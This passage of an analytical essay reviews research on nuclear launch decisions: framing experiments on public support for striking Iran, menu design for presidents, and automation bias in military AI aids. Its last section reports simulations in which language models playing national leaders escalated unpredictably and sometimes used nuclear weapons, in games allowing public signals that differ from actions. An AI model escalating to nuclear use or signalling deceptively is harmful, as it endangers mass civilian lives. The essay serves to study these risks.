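Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, designed the scenario that most of this research uses and published their results in 2017. They modeled it on Truman's choice in 1945. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, describes the mock news article that participants read. In it, Iran responds to sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the Pearl Harbor death toll, and a ground war follows. Participants chose between continuing the war, losing 20,000 American troops, and launching a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranians. Scientific American reports that about 56 percent approved the smaller strike and 48 percent the larger, and that about 59 percent would support a president who ordered either one.

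For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024, varying the number of American lives at stake. The sample had about equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats.

Each participant read one of fourteen versions of the story. Most versions projected that continuing the war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 Americans. Other versions omitted this figure and mentioned only political tension and public opposition. The nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians in half the versions and 2 million in the other half. All participants learned that the United States expected to win the war even without the strike. In nearly every version with projected American deaths, the strike would reduce them to zero.

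When the article left out American deaths, 13.8 percent preferred the smaller strike to the ground war and 14.8 percent preferred the larger. With 100 deaths projected, support passed 20 percent. Support rose with projected deaths and was similar for the two strikes until the projection reached 8,000. Beyond that, support for the smaller strike kept rising, while support for the larger changed little. At 40,000 projected deaths, support was 50 percent for the smaller strike and 35.9 percent for the larger.

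This pattern fits the curve. Mentioning the first hundred American deaths raised support by at least five percentage points, and the next 39,900 added less than thirty. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the version that didn't mention deaths gave a different reason to end the war and ran a month later. Two extra versions provided a cleaner test. In these, the strike cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and support was lower than when a strike cut them from 8,000 to zero, as the curve predicts.

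The indifference to Iranian deaths at low troop losses is weaker evidence of numbing than it looks. Each participant had seen only one death toll at this stage. People who rejected all nuclear use would have answered the same way for either toll, and so would people who gave Iranian lives no weight. Numbing may explain the answers of some of the other participants, but the percentages cannot show how many.

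Most participants never wanted a nuclear strike. About 70 percent of all preferences were for the ground war, although NTI's *Risky Business*, a blog from a group that works to reduce nuclear risk, reports that the 100,000-death strike was the most common choice. The percentages also vary between studies. Even with 40,000 troops at stake, Slovic and colleagues found less support than Sagan and Valentino had found with 20,000. The direction of these effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

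### Two strikes on one list

Later in the survey, participants learned that the military had revised its plan and could hit either of two places in the city. One strike would kill 100,000 people and the other 2 million. Everyone now chose among the same three options, the ground war and the two strikes.

| Strike offered first | Support when offered alone | Smaller strike, both listed | Larger strike, both listed | Either strike, both listed |
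|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first considered the 2-million-death strike, 37.4 percent changed their answer, but most of them had already chosen a nuclear strike. Of these, 259 switched to the smaller strike and 23 to the ground war. Another 169 moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, and one of them wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". The counts imply that nearly one in five of those who had refused a nuclear strike now accepted one.

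Post, Slovic and McDermott call this a decoy effect, and so does Scientific American. The journal article says that it is not, and the article is right. A decoy is an inferior option that lifts a better one already on the list, and here the new option was the better one. The formal sign of a decoy effect is

P(smaller strike | ground war, smaller strike, larger strike) > P(smaller strike | ground war, smaller strike)

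Only the people who had first seen the smaller strike could show a decoy effect, and their support for that strike fell from 31.6 to 28.2 percent once the larger one was also available. A decoy effect would have raised their support. In this group, 39 people moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, but 36 went the other way and 45 moved up to the larger strike. Many of those who wanted the larger strike wrote that they were angry and wished to punish Iran. People who want more Iranians killed do not see the larger strike as inferior, so it cannot work as a decoy for them.

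Some of the rise from 27.6 to 40.0 percent is reasonable, since a person can consistently refuse to kill 2 million people to save 20,000 but agree to kill 100,000. In the other group, 31.6 percent accepted the smaller strike when it was the only one offered, which suggests that this view accounts for about 4 of the 12 points. The rest is harder to justify. Participants were randomly assigned, and both groups ended with the same three options, yet 40.0 percent of one group and 32.2 percent of the other chose a nuclear strike. With more than a thousand people in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who had started from 2 million deaths seem to have treated 100,000 as a concession.

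Whether the longer list did harm depends on whether one counts nuclear use or deaths. Among people who first saw the larger strike, nuclear use became more popular, but the average number of Iranians killed per decision fell from 552,000 to about 137,000 because so many people switched to the smaller strike. Among those who first saw the smaller strike, support for nuclear use barely changed, but average deaths rose from about 32,000 to 108,000 because a few switched to the larger one. Seeing the numbers side by side reduced numbing by making 2 million deaths feel as bad as they are, but it also made 100,000 feel acceptable. The scenario left out what might follow a first nuclear strike, such as another country joining the war or using its own weapons. Anyone who fears those consequences most will care more about the rise in nuclear use than about the fall in deaths.

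### Punishment and protection

Slovic and colleagues also asked participants eight questions whose answers they took as signs of a punitive outlook. The questions covered the death penalty, belief in hell, abortion, gun rights, closing the southern border, Confederate monuments, whether some people deserve to suffer, and whether the country needs a "mighty leader" to destroy sinfulness. Participants who gave five or more punitive answers were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who gave one or none. More than 40 percent of the most punitive group would have killed 100,000 or 2 million civilians to save 100 American soldiers. But when the article did not mention American deaths, no more than 20 percent of that group supported a strike.

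Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support the smaller strike (43.5 versus 20.6 percent). Among the most punitive people in each party, support was almost equal (46.9 and 46.7 percent). Slovic and colleagues conclude that the difference is more psychological than political. This is doubtful, because views on abortion, guns, the border and Confederate monuments are a large part of what divides the parties, so matching people on these questions comes close to matching them on party.

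Women supported nuclear strikes more often than men in all ten versions of the article in which a strike would reduce a stated number of American deaths to zero. When the article did not mention American deaths, women supported strikes less often than men. The women's written comments suggest that they wanted to protect the troops. Women who chose a strike were more likely than men who did to call their preference slight.

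The strongest predictor of choosing the smaller strike was agreeing that killing 100,000 was "somehow better" than killing 2 million. Among highly punitive people, 70 to 80 percent of those who thought this important chose the smaller strike, compared with 10 to 22 percent of those who did not. But participants answered this question after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it. In *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons*, Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025) also linked people's reasoning to the choice they had already made. The gap between the two randomly assigned groups is better evidence that comparing options changes people's choices.

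### Anger and fear

The affect heuristic would matter most in the hours after an attack. Post, Slovic and McDermott cite earlier research in which fear led people to see more risk and act cautiously, while anger led them to see less risk and take more risks. They asked civilians and military personnel to imagine a coercive attack on the United States. Of the military personnel, 89 percent expected to feel high anger and 29 percent high fear.

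These two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 18 percent expected both. The article does not give the sample size, the respondents' ranks, how the researchers found them, what counted as "high", or what the respondents would have chosen to do. Predicting anger is different from feeling it, and military respondents may be reluctant to admit to fear. The result is a reason to study anger in people who would advise a president, but it is too limited to support a claim about how they would behave.

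Fear may also stop making leaders cautious once missiles are in the air. It restrains a leader when firing is risky and waiting is safe, as in the Iran scenario. When a president is deciding whether to launch under attack, waiting looks dangerous too, and a frightened president might fire to escape that danger.

### When "do not launch" is on the list

A president can always decide not to launch, but advisers may not mention that option. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, suspected that a leader under stress might forget it. She and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the president's code card. Participants play the president during an apparent missile attack and have about 15 minutes to decide what to do.

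Weiner and Kütt ran their sessions from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. Participants could choose among three nuclear strikes, with estimated deaths from 5 million to 45 million. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian reporter's account from that December, Kütt said that most had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond, which participants apparently had to think of themselves.

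Kütt's remark does not show that the list of strikes caused the result, because the participants, unlike the people in the Iran surveys, also believed within the story that missiles were on their way. A later seminar summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes one experiment and two controlled observations. It says, without giving numbers, that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in such a crisis. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed, for release on 1 December 2025. Other researchers could use them to check how many participants asked whether they had to fire at all.

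Weiner then ran a survey experiment to test how the list of options affects the choice. One version listed only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, and another added the option not to launch. Scientific American reports that more people chose not to launch when the survey explicitly offered that option. The additional people would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that they had wanted another option all along but lacked the presence of mind to ask for it.

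That conclusion depends on whether participants who saw only strikes could still refuse, for instance by writing in an answer, and the public accounts omit this detail. If participants could refuse, many of them overlooked restraint, as Weiner thinks a president might. If they had to pick a strike, the rise in refusals shows only that some people dislike all three strikes. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente report in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, without figures, that many people choose "no launch" when they see it and most choose some form of retaliation when they do not. In early 2026 the three still listed the study, by Weiner, Slovic, Astrid Kause, Post and Kütt, as a manuscript, and it appears to be unpublished. Until its numbers and questions are public, it is only weak evidence for listing restraint as an option.

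### Redesigning the menu

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page and in the same format as the strike options, along with credible non-nuclear responses and signals that could calm the crisis. Weiner would give the choice not to launch "equal visual and audio support" in the briefing. This would cost almost nothing and would take no power from the president.

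An option that says only "pause and verify" would be little help to a president with eight minutes left. The strike options come with targets and expected results, and a pause needs the same kind of detail. The page could state when the next radar should confirm or contradict the warning, which missiles the country might lose by waiting, and which submarines could still retaliate afterwards. Without that detail, a strike would probably look like the more serious option.

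Post, Slovic and McDermott also want advisers to compare nuclear options with conventional ones and with no response, so that a strike does not seem good merely because the alternative is a worse strike. The Iran experiments suggest that this will not be enough. Every list included the ground war, and support for a nuclear strike still rose to 40 percent in one group. The order of presentation seems to have mattered more. Advisers could first ask whether even the least destructive nuclear strike is justified, and present larger ones only if the answer is yes. In the experiment, people who saw the smaller strike first were no more willing to use nuclear weapons after seeing both. However, a few then switched to the larger strike, and nobody has tested this order with officials.

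The third proposal is to make the consequences vivid. Briefers would describe the immediate deaths and the long-term humanitarian, economic and environmental damage, and Slovic and colleagues suggest using simulations and personal stories. None of these experiments tested whether vivid accounts of victims reduce support for a strike. The effect could depend on whose suffering the president sees. Pictures of dead American soldiers might increase support, since the thought of losing American troops raised support for nuclear weapons in the surveys. An attack would also leave little time for stories, so this idea fits training, or a decision over several days, much better than the emergency call. The same researchers recommend structured dissent and planning in advance, which would change the procedure more than what is on the page.

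Software could make this problem worse if it can draft many strike plans in the time that staff once needed for one. A president may then see more strikes, including more small ones that look mild beside the rest. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI could amplify blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. The surveys described here used only options written by researchers, so how people would respond to an AI's list is unknown. But a fixed template could require any such program to include an option for restraint and state the drawbacks of waiting, whatever else it generates.

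### Volunteers, values and steering

An online volunteer who imagines a war for a small payment is in a very different position from a president, who has advisers, intelligence and a place in history to consider, and would have to live with the result. Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that leaders have the same brains as everyone else, and that expertise does not protect them from numbing or misleading comparisons. This is plausible, but they do not test it. American leaders also chose not to use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam despite heavy losses. Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to memories of Hiroshima and fear of Soviet and Chinese escalation, neither of which a survey can easily reproduce.

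A little evidence comes from people closer to power. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025) reports an experiment in which British parliamentarians and American and British government employees were more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a non-nuclear country when they learned that the public supported it. So officials' views do change depending on what experimenters tell them. But listening to voters is part of a politician's job, and the experiment did not change the list of options.

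The Iran scenario has also become more realistic since the survey, which took place more than a year before American strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned in May 2026 that the president shows many of the psychological characteristics that may trigger unwise nuclear use. Their warning applies survey averages to one man judged from a distance, which is much weaker evidence than the survey itself. The problem also extends beyond the United States. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personal regimes with few checks, which leaves more room for biases such as the prominence effect.

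Some disturbing answers also reflect values rather than errors. Many people believe that a government owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians, and some respondents believed that no Iranian was innocent. One can condemn these views, and the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but a person who holds them and votes for a strike has not made a mistake in reasoning. Calling a choice biased requires a stated standard, and the fairest one here is the chooser's own. Putting national security first is then a bias only if the president, asked outside a crisis, would have given other goals more weight.

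Two results fail this test more clearly. Saving 8,000 soldiers should be worth about the same whether or not another 12,000 die, but fewer people supported a strike when the other 12,000 died. The gap between 32.2 and 40.0 percent is better evidence, because no set of values explains why people would judge the same three options differently just because they saw one of them first. These inconsistencies affected a minority of participants, but they could still determine the outcome in a system where one person decides.

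Critics can fairly reply that listing "do not launch" also steers the president. No menu is neutral, because some option has to come first and someone has to choose the wording. The people proposing these changes also have their own aims. Slovic, for example, argues for abolishing nuclear weapons, and a reform that makes launches rarer does not necessarily improve decisions. A defender of deterrence might worry that an enemy who knew the menu encouraged restraint would fear retaliation less.

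But a list that contains only strikes influences the president at least as much, and it omits a choice the president is legally free to make. Including every real choice is easier to defend than hiding one, whichever option the fuller list favors. The remaining influence of order and wording could be measured in training by giving the same official the same crisis on different days, with the options reordered or reworded. If the official's choice changed with the presentation, the designers would know that the presentation was affecting a decision that should depend on the official's judgment.

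## When people trust AI advice too much or too little

Even with a complete list of options, a president or duty officer must judge how far to trust the software that assessed the threat or drafted the list. They can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an officer might report an attack because software has labeled a satellite launch a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. An officer might overlook a missile on the raw radar plot because the software did not mark it.

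Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting automated advice that deserves trust. It can be just as deadly. The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct data from their combat system before they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might launch after rejecting a correct finding that an alarm was false. Calibrated reliance, which avoids both faults, means following advice as far as its actual reliability in the case at hand warrants.

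### Right and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort people's responses to advice into four outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (commission) | Correct rejection |

Errors of omission have no place in this table, because they happen when the software gives no advice at all. The table also scores results, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. Suppose an officer must decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and both kinds are equally common. The officer alone is right 80 percent of the time, the decision aid is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the aid is

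(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83 percent.

The officer should follow the aid, and will still be wrong in 17 percent of the disagreements. Under the table's definition, each of those errors would count as automation bias, although the officer had no better policy available. If the aid were right only 60 percent of the time overall, it would be right in just 27 percent of the disagreements, and the officer should keep the first answer. To show a real bias, an experimenter must therefore show that a person followed wrong advice despite having good grounds to reject it, such as plain evidence on the screen or a known history of errors.

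### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the losses partly to failures in the software that tracks objects in the air and in the electronic system meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. It also attributes them partly to an established practice of leaving Patriot on its automated settings.

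*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Patriot as its example of an error of commission. It contrasts the Army, whose training and procedures for Patriot leaned toward trusting the system, with the Navy, which leaned toward the human operator when it ran Aegis, a similar system for defending ships.

It is therefore unclear whether the shootdowns reveal bias in the crews or in the people who wrote their procedures. A crew trained to trust the software is following procedure when it does so, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin do not count it as an operator's automation bias when standing procedures require more trust than a system's accuracy warrants. In nuclear command, better training for individual officers would do little good if the checklist required them to accept the software's assessment.

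Like officials deciding whether to launch under attack, the Patriot crews had to act quickly against what looked like an incoming missile, and waiting seemed dangerous. But a Patriot battery can fire without a conference of senior officials. Two accidents are also not enough to establish how often crews trusted the software too much without knowing how often they rightly overruled it.

### A baseline from nine countries

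Experiments can supply those missing counts. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds. In these, they had seven or ten seconds per airplane, and parts of it were hidden.

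In most rounds, a decision aid then offered its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The experimenters presented the aid as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

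Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they switched to the advised answer in a little under half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how often people with different backgrounds in AI change their answers after AI advice. They measured background by a short quiz, general familiarity and hands-on experience. Their model predicts that people with the least background would change their answer 20 percent of the time, those with somewhat more 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate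 their grasp of it.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Its top end also represents few people, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. A smaller but more telling result concerns people who had done badly in practice. When those with little background in AI changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was an improvement about half the time, the same as chance. For those with the most background, it was an improvement nearly 70 percent of the time.

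Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to that of a well-tested aid. They changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the aid was supposedly well tested, and more often for the AI when it was still in testing, so they did not simply favor machines. The closest nuclear counterpart is a duty officer classifying a radar track, who would have far more training and far more at stake.

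### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured the four outcomes using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the airplane against a guide.

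| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are about twice the raw ones because they divide by about half as many rounds. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in all, and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them. That makes about 519 rounds, close to the 516 in the table, so the table must include both right and wrong advice. Only wrong advice can mislead anyone, and about half the advice was wrong, so the adjusted figures use half the rounds. This gives 20 out of 258 for the cadets, or 7.8 percent, and 143 out of 796 for the civilians, or 18.0 percent.

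The adjusted figures come from a statistical model that used only 870 rounds with wrong advice. The model adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI, but this barely changed the result. The higher figures are more useful because they estimate how often a person who receives wrong advice will follow it.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. If about half the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" 229 of about 258 correct recommendations, or nearly nine in ten, and the civilians "rejected" a similar share. Such a high rate is hard to believe for people who could check the answer. Kahn and colleagues probably counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. Participants whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch, so they would have counted as rejecting advice they agreed with.

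The cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. If they did as well on their first answers here, about 199 of the 258 needed no correction, and only about 30 of the 229 "rejections" were refusals to fix a mistake. Both estimates are rough reconstructions from the totals. According to the paper, the test of automation bias included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but there are too many rounds for that. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that cadets were as prone to it as civilians. Neither conclusion is safe if most of the "rejections" were cases in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

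The gap in automation bias is better supported, although its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more discerning. But the cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, who got only 52 percent of their practice rounds right, and people who can identify the airplane can see that the advice is wrong. The gap remained after controlling for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The gap may also reflect that the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

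Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested aid as for one still in testing (8.5 versus 4.6 percent), and hardly distinguished between AI and human advice. The comparable civilians ignored both differences. The cadets' response fits calibrated reliance, given what they knew. In this experiment, however, the aid labeled as well tested was wrong just as often as the other.

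The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because participants who got no advice gave one answer and moved on. This is a large gap for nuclear warning, since software that removes false tracks from a display might also remove a real missile, and an officer relying on that display would not know anything was missing.

### Israeli personnel and AI targeting

The largest military study points toward distrust of AI advice. For *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech built a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

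Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the decision aid. The gap was especially large when the strike was likely to cause a high level of harm to civilians and their property. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap, and the study found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, says only that explanatory features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's comment there, the extra detail consisted of three items of source data.

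Participants may have been right to refuse more of the strikes proposed by AI if its information really was less reliable than an officer's. Comparing approval rates for the two sources also cannot show whether people trusted either one too much. If only half the proposed strikes deserved approval, and participants approved 80 percent of those from officers and 70 percent of those from AI, they would have over-trusted both. Nor can approval rates alone show whether an explanation that closes the gap improved people's judgment or only made the AI more persuasive. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

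Reports from the war in Gaza suggest that analysts trusted AI advice too much. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) recounts newspaper reports in which Israeli intelligence sources alleged that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender and acted as a "rubber stamp". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

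Both the allegations and the experiment could be accurate, because an analyst who must clear a long list under pressure may work very differently from a volunteer who considers a few cases while researchers watch. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human staff identify a hundred targets in a year and an AI system produces fifty in a day. A nuclear alarm would rarely reach a president, so this kind of haste is more likely among warning crews. Routine calls about warning data averaged about seven a day in 1979 and 1980.

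### A false warning from a trusted aid

The experiment closest to nuclear warning is also the smallest, with 113 participants. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarizes the experiment, an undergraduate thesis that put participants through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 indicators of how likely a North Korean attack was. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of an attack and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

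One group worked from the indicators alone. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data and was based on the same 25 indicators. Tao had actually written the assessments. The aid performed well in all four early crises for one of these groups, but for the other it failed once, rating an obviously low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

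In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly safe, but the aid gave a 67 percent chance of an attack and recommended striking first. Among participants who had never seen the aid fail, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an aid and 9.1 percent of those who had seen it fail.

With 113 participants, those percentages are possible only if the groups had 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 launched. The main result therefore depends on about eight extra launches. The 23-percentage-point gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 41 points. Tao lists other weaknesses: about two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, only one scenario tested for bias, and no group received the same advice from a human. People might have believed a respected analyst just as readily, in which case the result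 would show trust in advice generally.

The aid estimated the danger and also recommended a strike. Across all five crises, participants became more likely than not to launch when they put the chance of an attack above about 61 percent. Someone who simply accepted the aid's estimate of 67 percent was already past that point. Striking at 61 percent makes sense, under the rule for deciding when to launch, only if a false launch is at most about 1.6 times as harmful as a missed attack. Very few people would endorse that ratio on reflection. The launches may therefore reflect a low threshold for nuclear war as much as excessive trust in software.

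The scenario also differs from Petrov's. He had to say whether missiles already on his screen were real, while Tao's participants predicted an attack and could strike before it began. Theirs is closer to a crisis that builds over days, in which an AI threat assessment might persuade leaders that the other side is about to fire.

Seeing the aid fail once apparently fixed the problem, and Tao recommends showing operators such failures in training. But the experiment tested people only on a case in which the aid was wrong. Participants who had seen it fail might have learned to judge its advice better, or they might have started ignoring it. Finding out which happened would take another test, in which the aid was right and the indicators were hard to read.

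### Why the results differ

These studies used different people, tasks and definitions of error, so comparing their main results cannot isolate a cause. The effects of changes made within a single experiment are better evidence.

Higher stakes seem to make people warier of machines, as the Israeli personnel were when a strike threatened more civilians. It is sensible to demand stronger evidence before a more harmful act, but that alone does not justify treating the same evidence differently because it came from software. A nuclear launch has the highest stakes, so leaders will probably be slow to accept an AI's recommendation to fire. The effect is harder to predict once missiles appear to be in the air, because rejecting the warning then looks as dangerous as believing it.

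People also rely less on advice when they can see the answer for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short films, each seen through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. A stranger, sometimes armed and sometimes carrying a camera or phone, approached friendly troops, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels that imitated AI object recognition. The cadets' decisions did not differ significantly whether the labels were right, wrong or absent, although the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The cadets could see the object, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong.

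Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with better-hidden features, so we can't tell which mattered. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research showing that time pressure increases automation bias, but none of the experiments here varied time alone. Being able to check advice also doesn't protect people who don't check it. Tao's participants could read all 25 indicators, but nearly a third of those with the apparently flawless aid still followed it.

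A duty officer and a president would face these conditions to different degrees. The officer knows the equipment, has seen many false alarms and can compare the software's output with raw sensor readings, as the crews did in June 1980. The officer is therefore more like the Australian cadets, although a radar plot is much harder to read than a film of a person with a rifle. The president has no raw data, little or no experience with the software and a few minutes to decide, and in those respects is more like a civilian who cannot identify the airplane.

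Even a president who distrusts AI may not recognize its advice, because a general would probably deliver it. In the Israeli experiments, people gave more credence to information from human officers. If an officer repeats an AI's conclusion without naming its source, the president may trust it as if it were an independent human judgment. The experiments involved targeting decisions, so applying them to a nuclear conference call is an inference, but Shanahan's concern that leaders may not know when AI has shaped their picture of events makes the problem a practical one.

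### When the aid is almost always right

Improving an aid's accuracy can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Tao's two AI groups differed in the same way. Checking takes effort, and people do less of it after hundreds of checks in a row without finding an error. They also lose practice at the task, which makes them worse at noticing the aid's errors.

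A more accurate aid can be safer overall even if its users catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one aid is wrong in 1 case in 10 and its users catch 80 percent of its errors, so 20 errors in every 1,000 cases get through. Another is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 10 percent of its errors. With the second aid, fewer than one error per 1,000 cases gets through.

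It is dangerous to assume that people will catch the same share of errors as before. A designer who assumed that users of the second aid would still catch 80 percent of its errors would expect one uncaught error in 5,000 cases. The true rate would be about one in 1,100, more than four times as high. Officials who defend the use of AI in nuclear warning by pointing to human review need to know what share of errors the reviewers catch when the system has been right for years.

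People can also come to trust an aid on very little evidence. Tao's participants had seen the aid do well four times, but one that was right only half the time would do as well once in 16 tries. Even a year of correct daily assessments is statistically compatible with an error rate of nearly 1 percent. That figure applies only if the next day is like the others, which is least likely in a crisis.

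Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very reliable warning aid may be false, as with the single sensor in the earlier example. An officer with calibrated reliance would trust the aid almost completely when it reported no attack, but would trust its alarms very little. Frequent false alarms might lead officers to doubt the aid, at the risk that they would also dismiss a real attack. If false alarms were rare, officers would learn to trust the aid, mostly because it correctly reported every day that no attack was under way. They would learn almost nothing from ten years of such reports about how far to trust its first report of an attack.

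## What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

Users need to know what a language model tends to advise to judge how far to rely on it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to write plausible replies to what users type. Researchers have tested them in simulated nuclear crises for several years, mostly to find out whether they escalate.

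The claim that language models escalate nuclear crises can mean three things. A model may escalate when it plays a national leader. It may give escalatory advice to someone else. Or its advice may lead someone to escalate when they would otherwise have held back. Each needs separate evidence, because a model that plays a reckless president in a game may still give cautious advice, and people may ignore its advice either way.

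### How a simulation works

The experimenter gives the model a role, a description of the crisis and a list of available moves. The model returns a move, usually with reasons. An ordinary computer program applies the game's rules to compute the result, then prompts the model for its next move. If two models play opposing countries, the program does this for both. Afterwards the experimenter scores the game, for example by the most violent move each side made.

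In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) ran an early crisis simulation with five language models that are now long out of date. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

The best-known simulation of 2026 was run at King's College London for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

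On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, and both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models these numbers.

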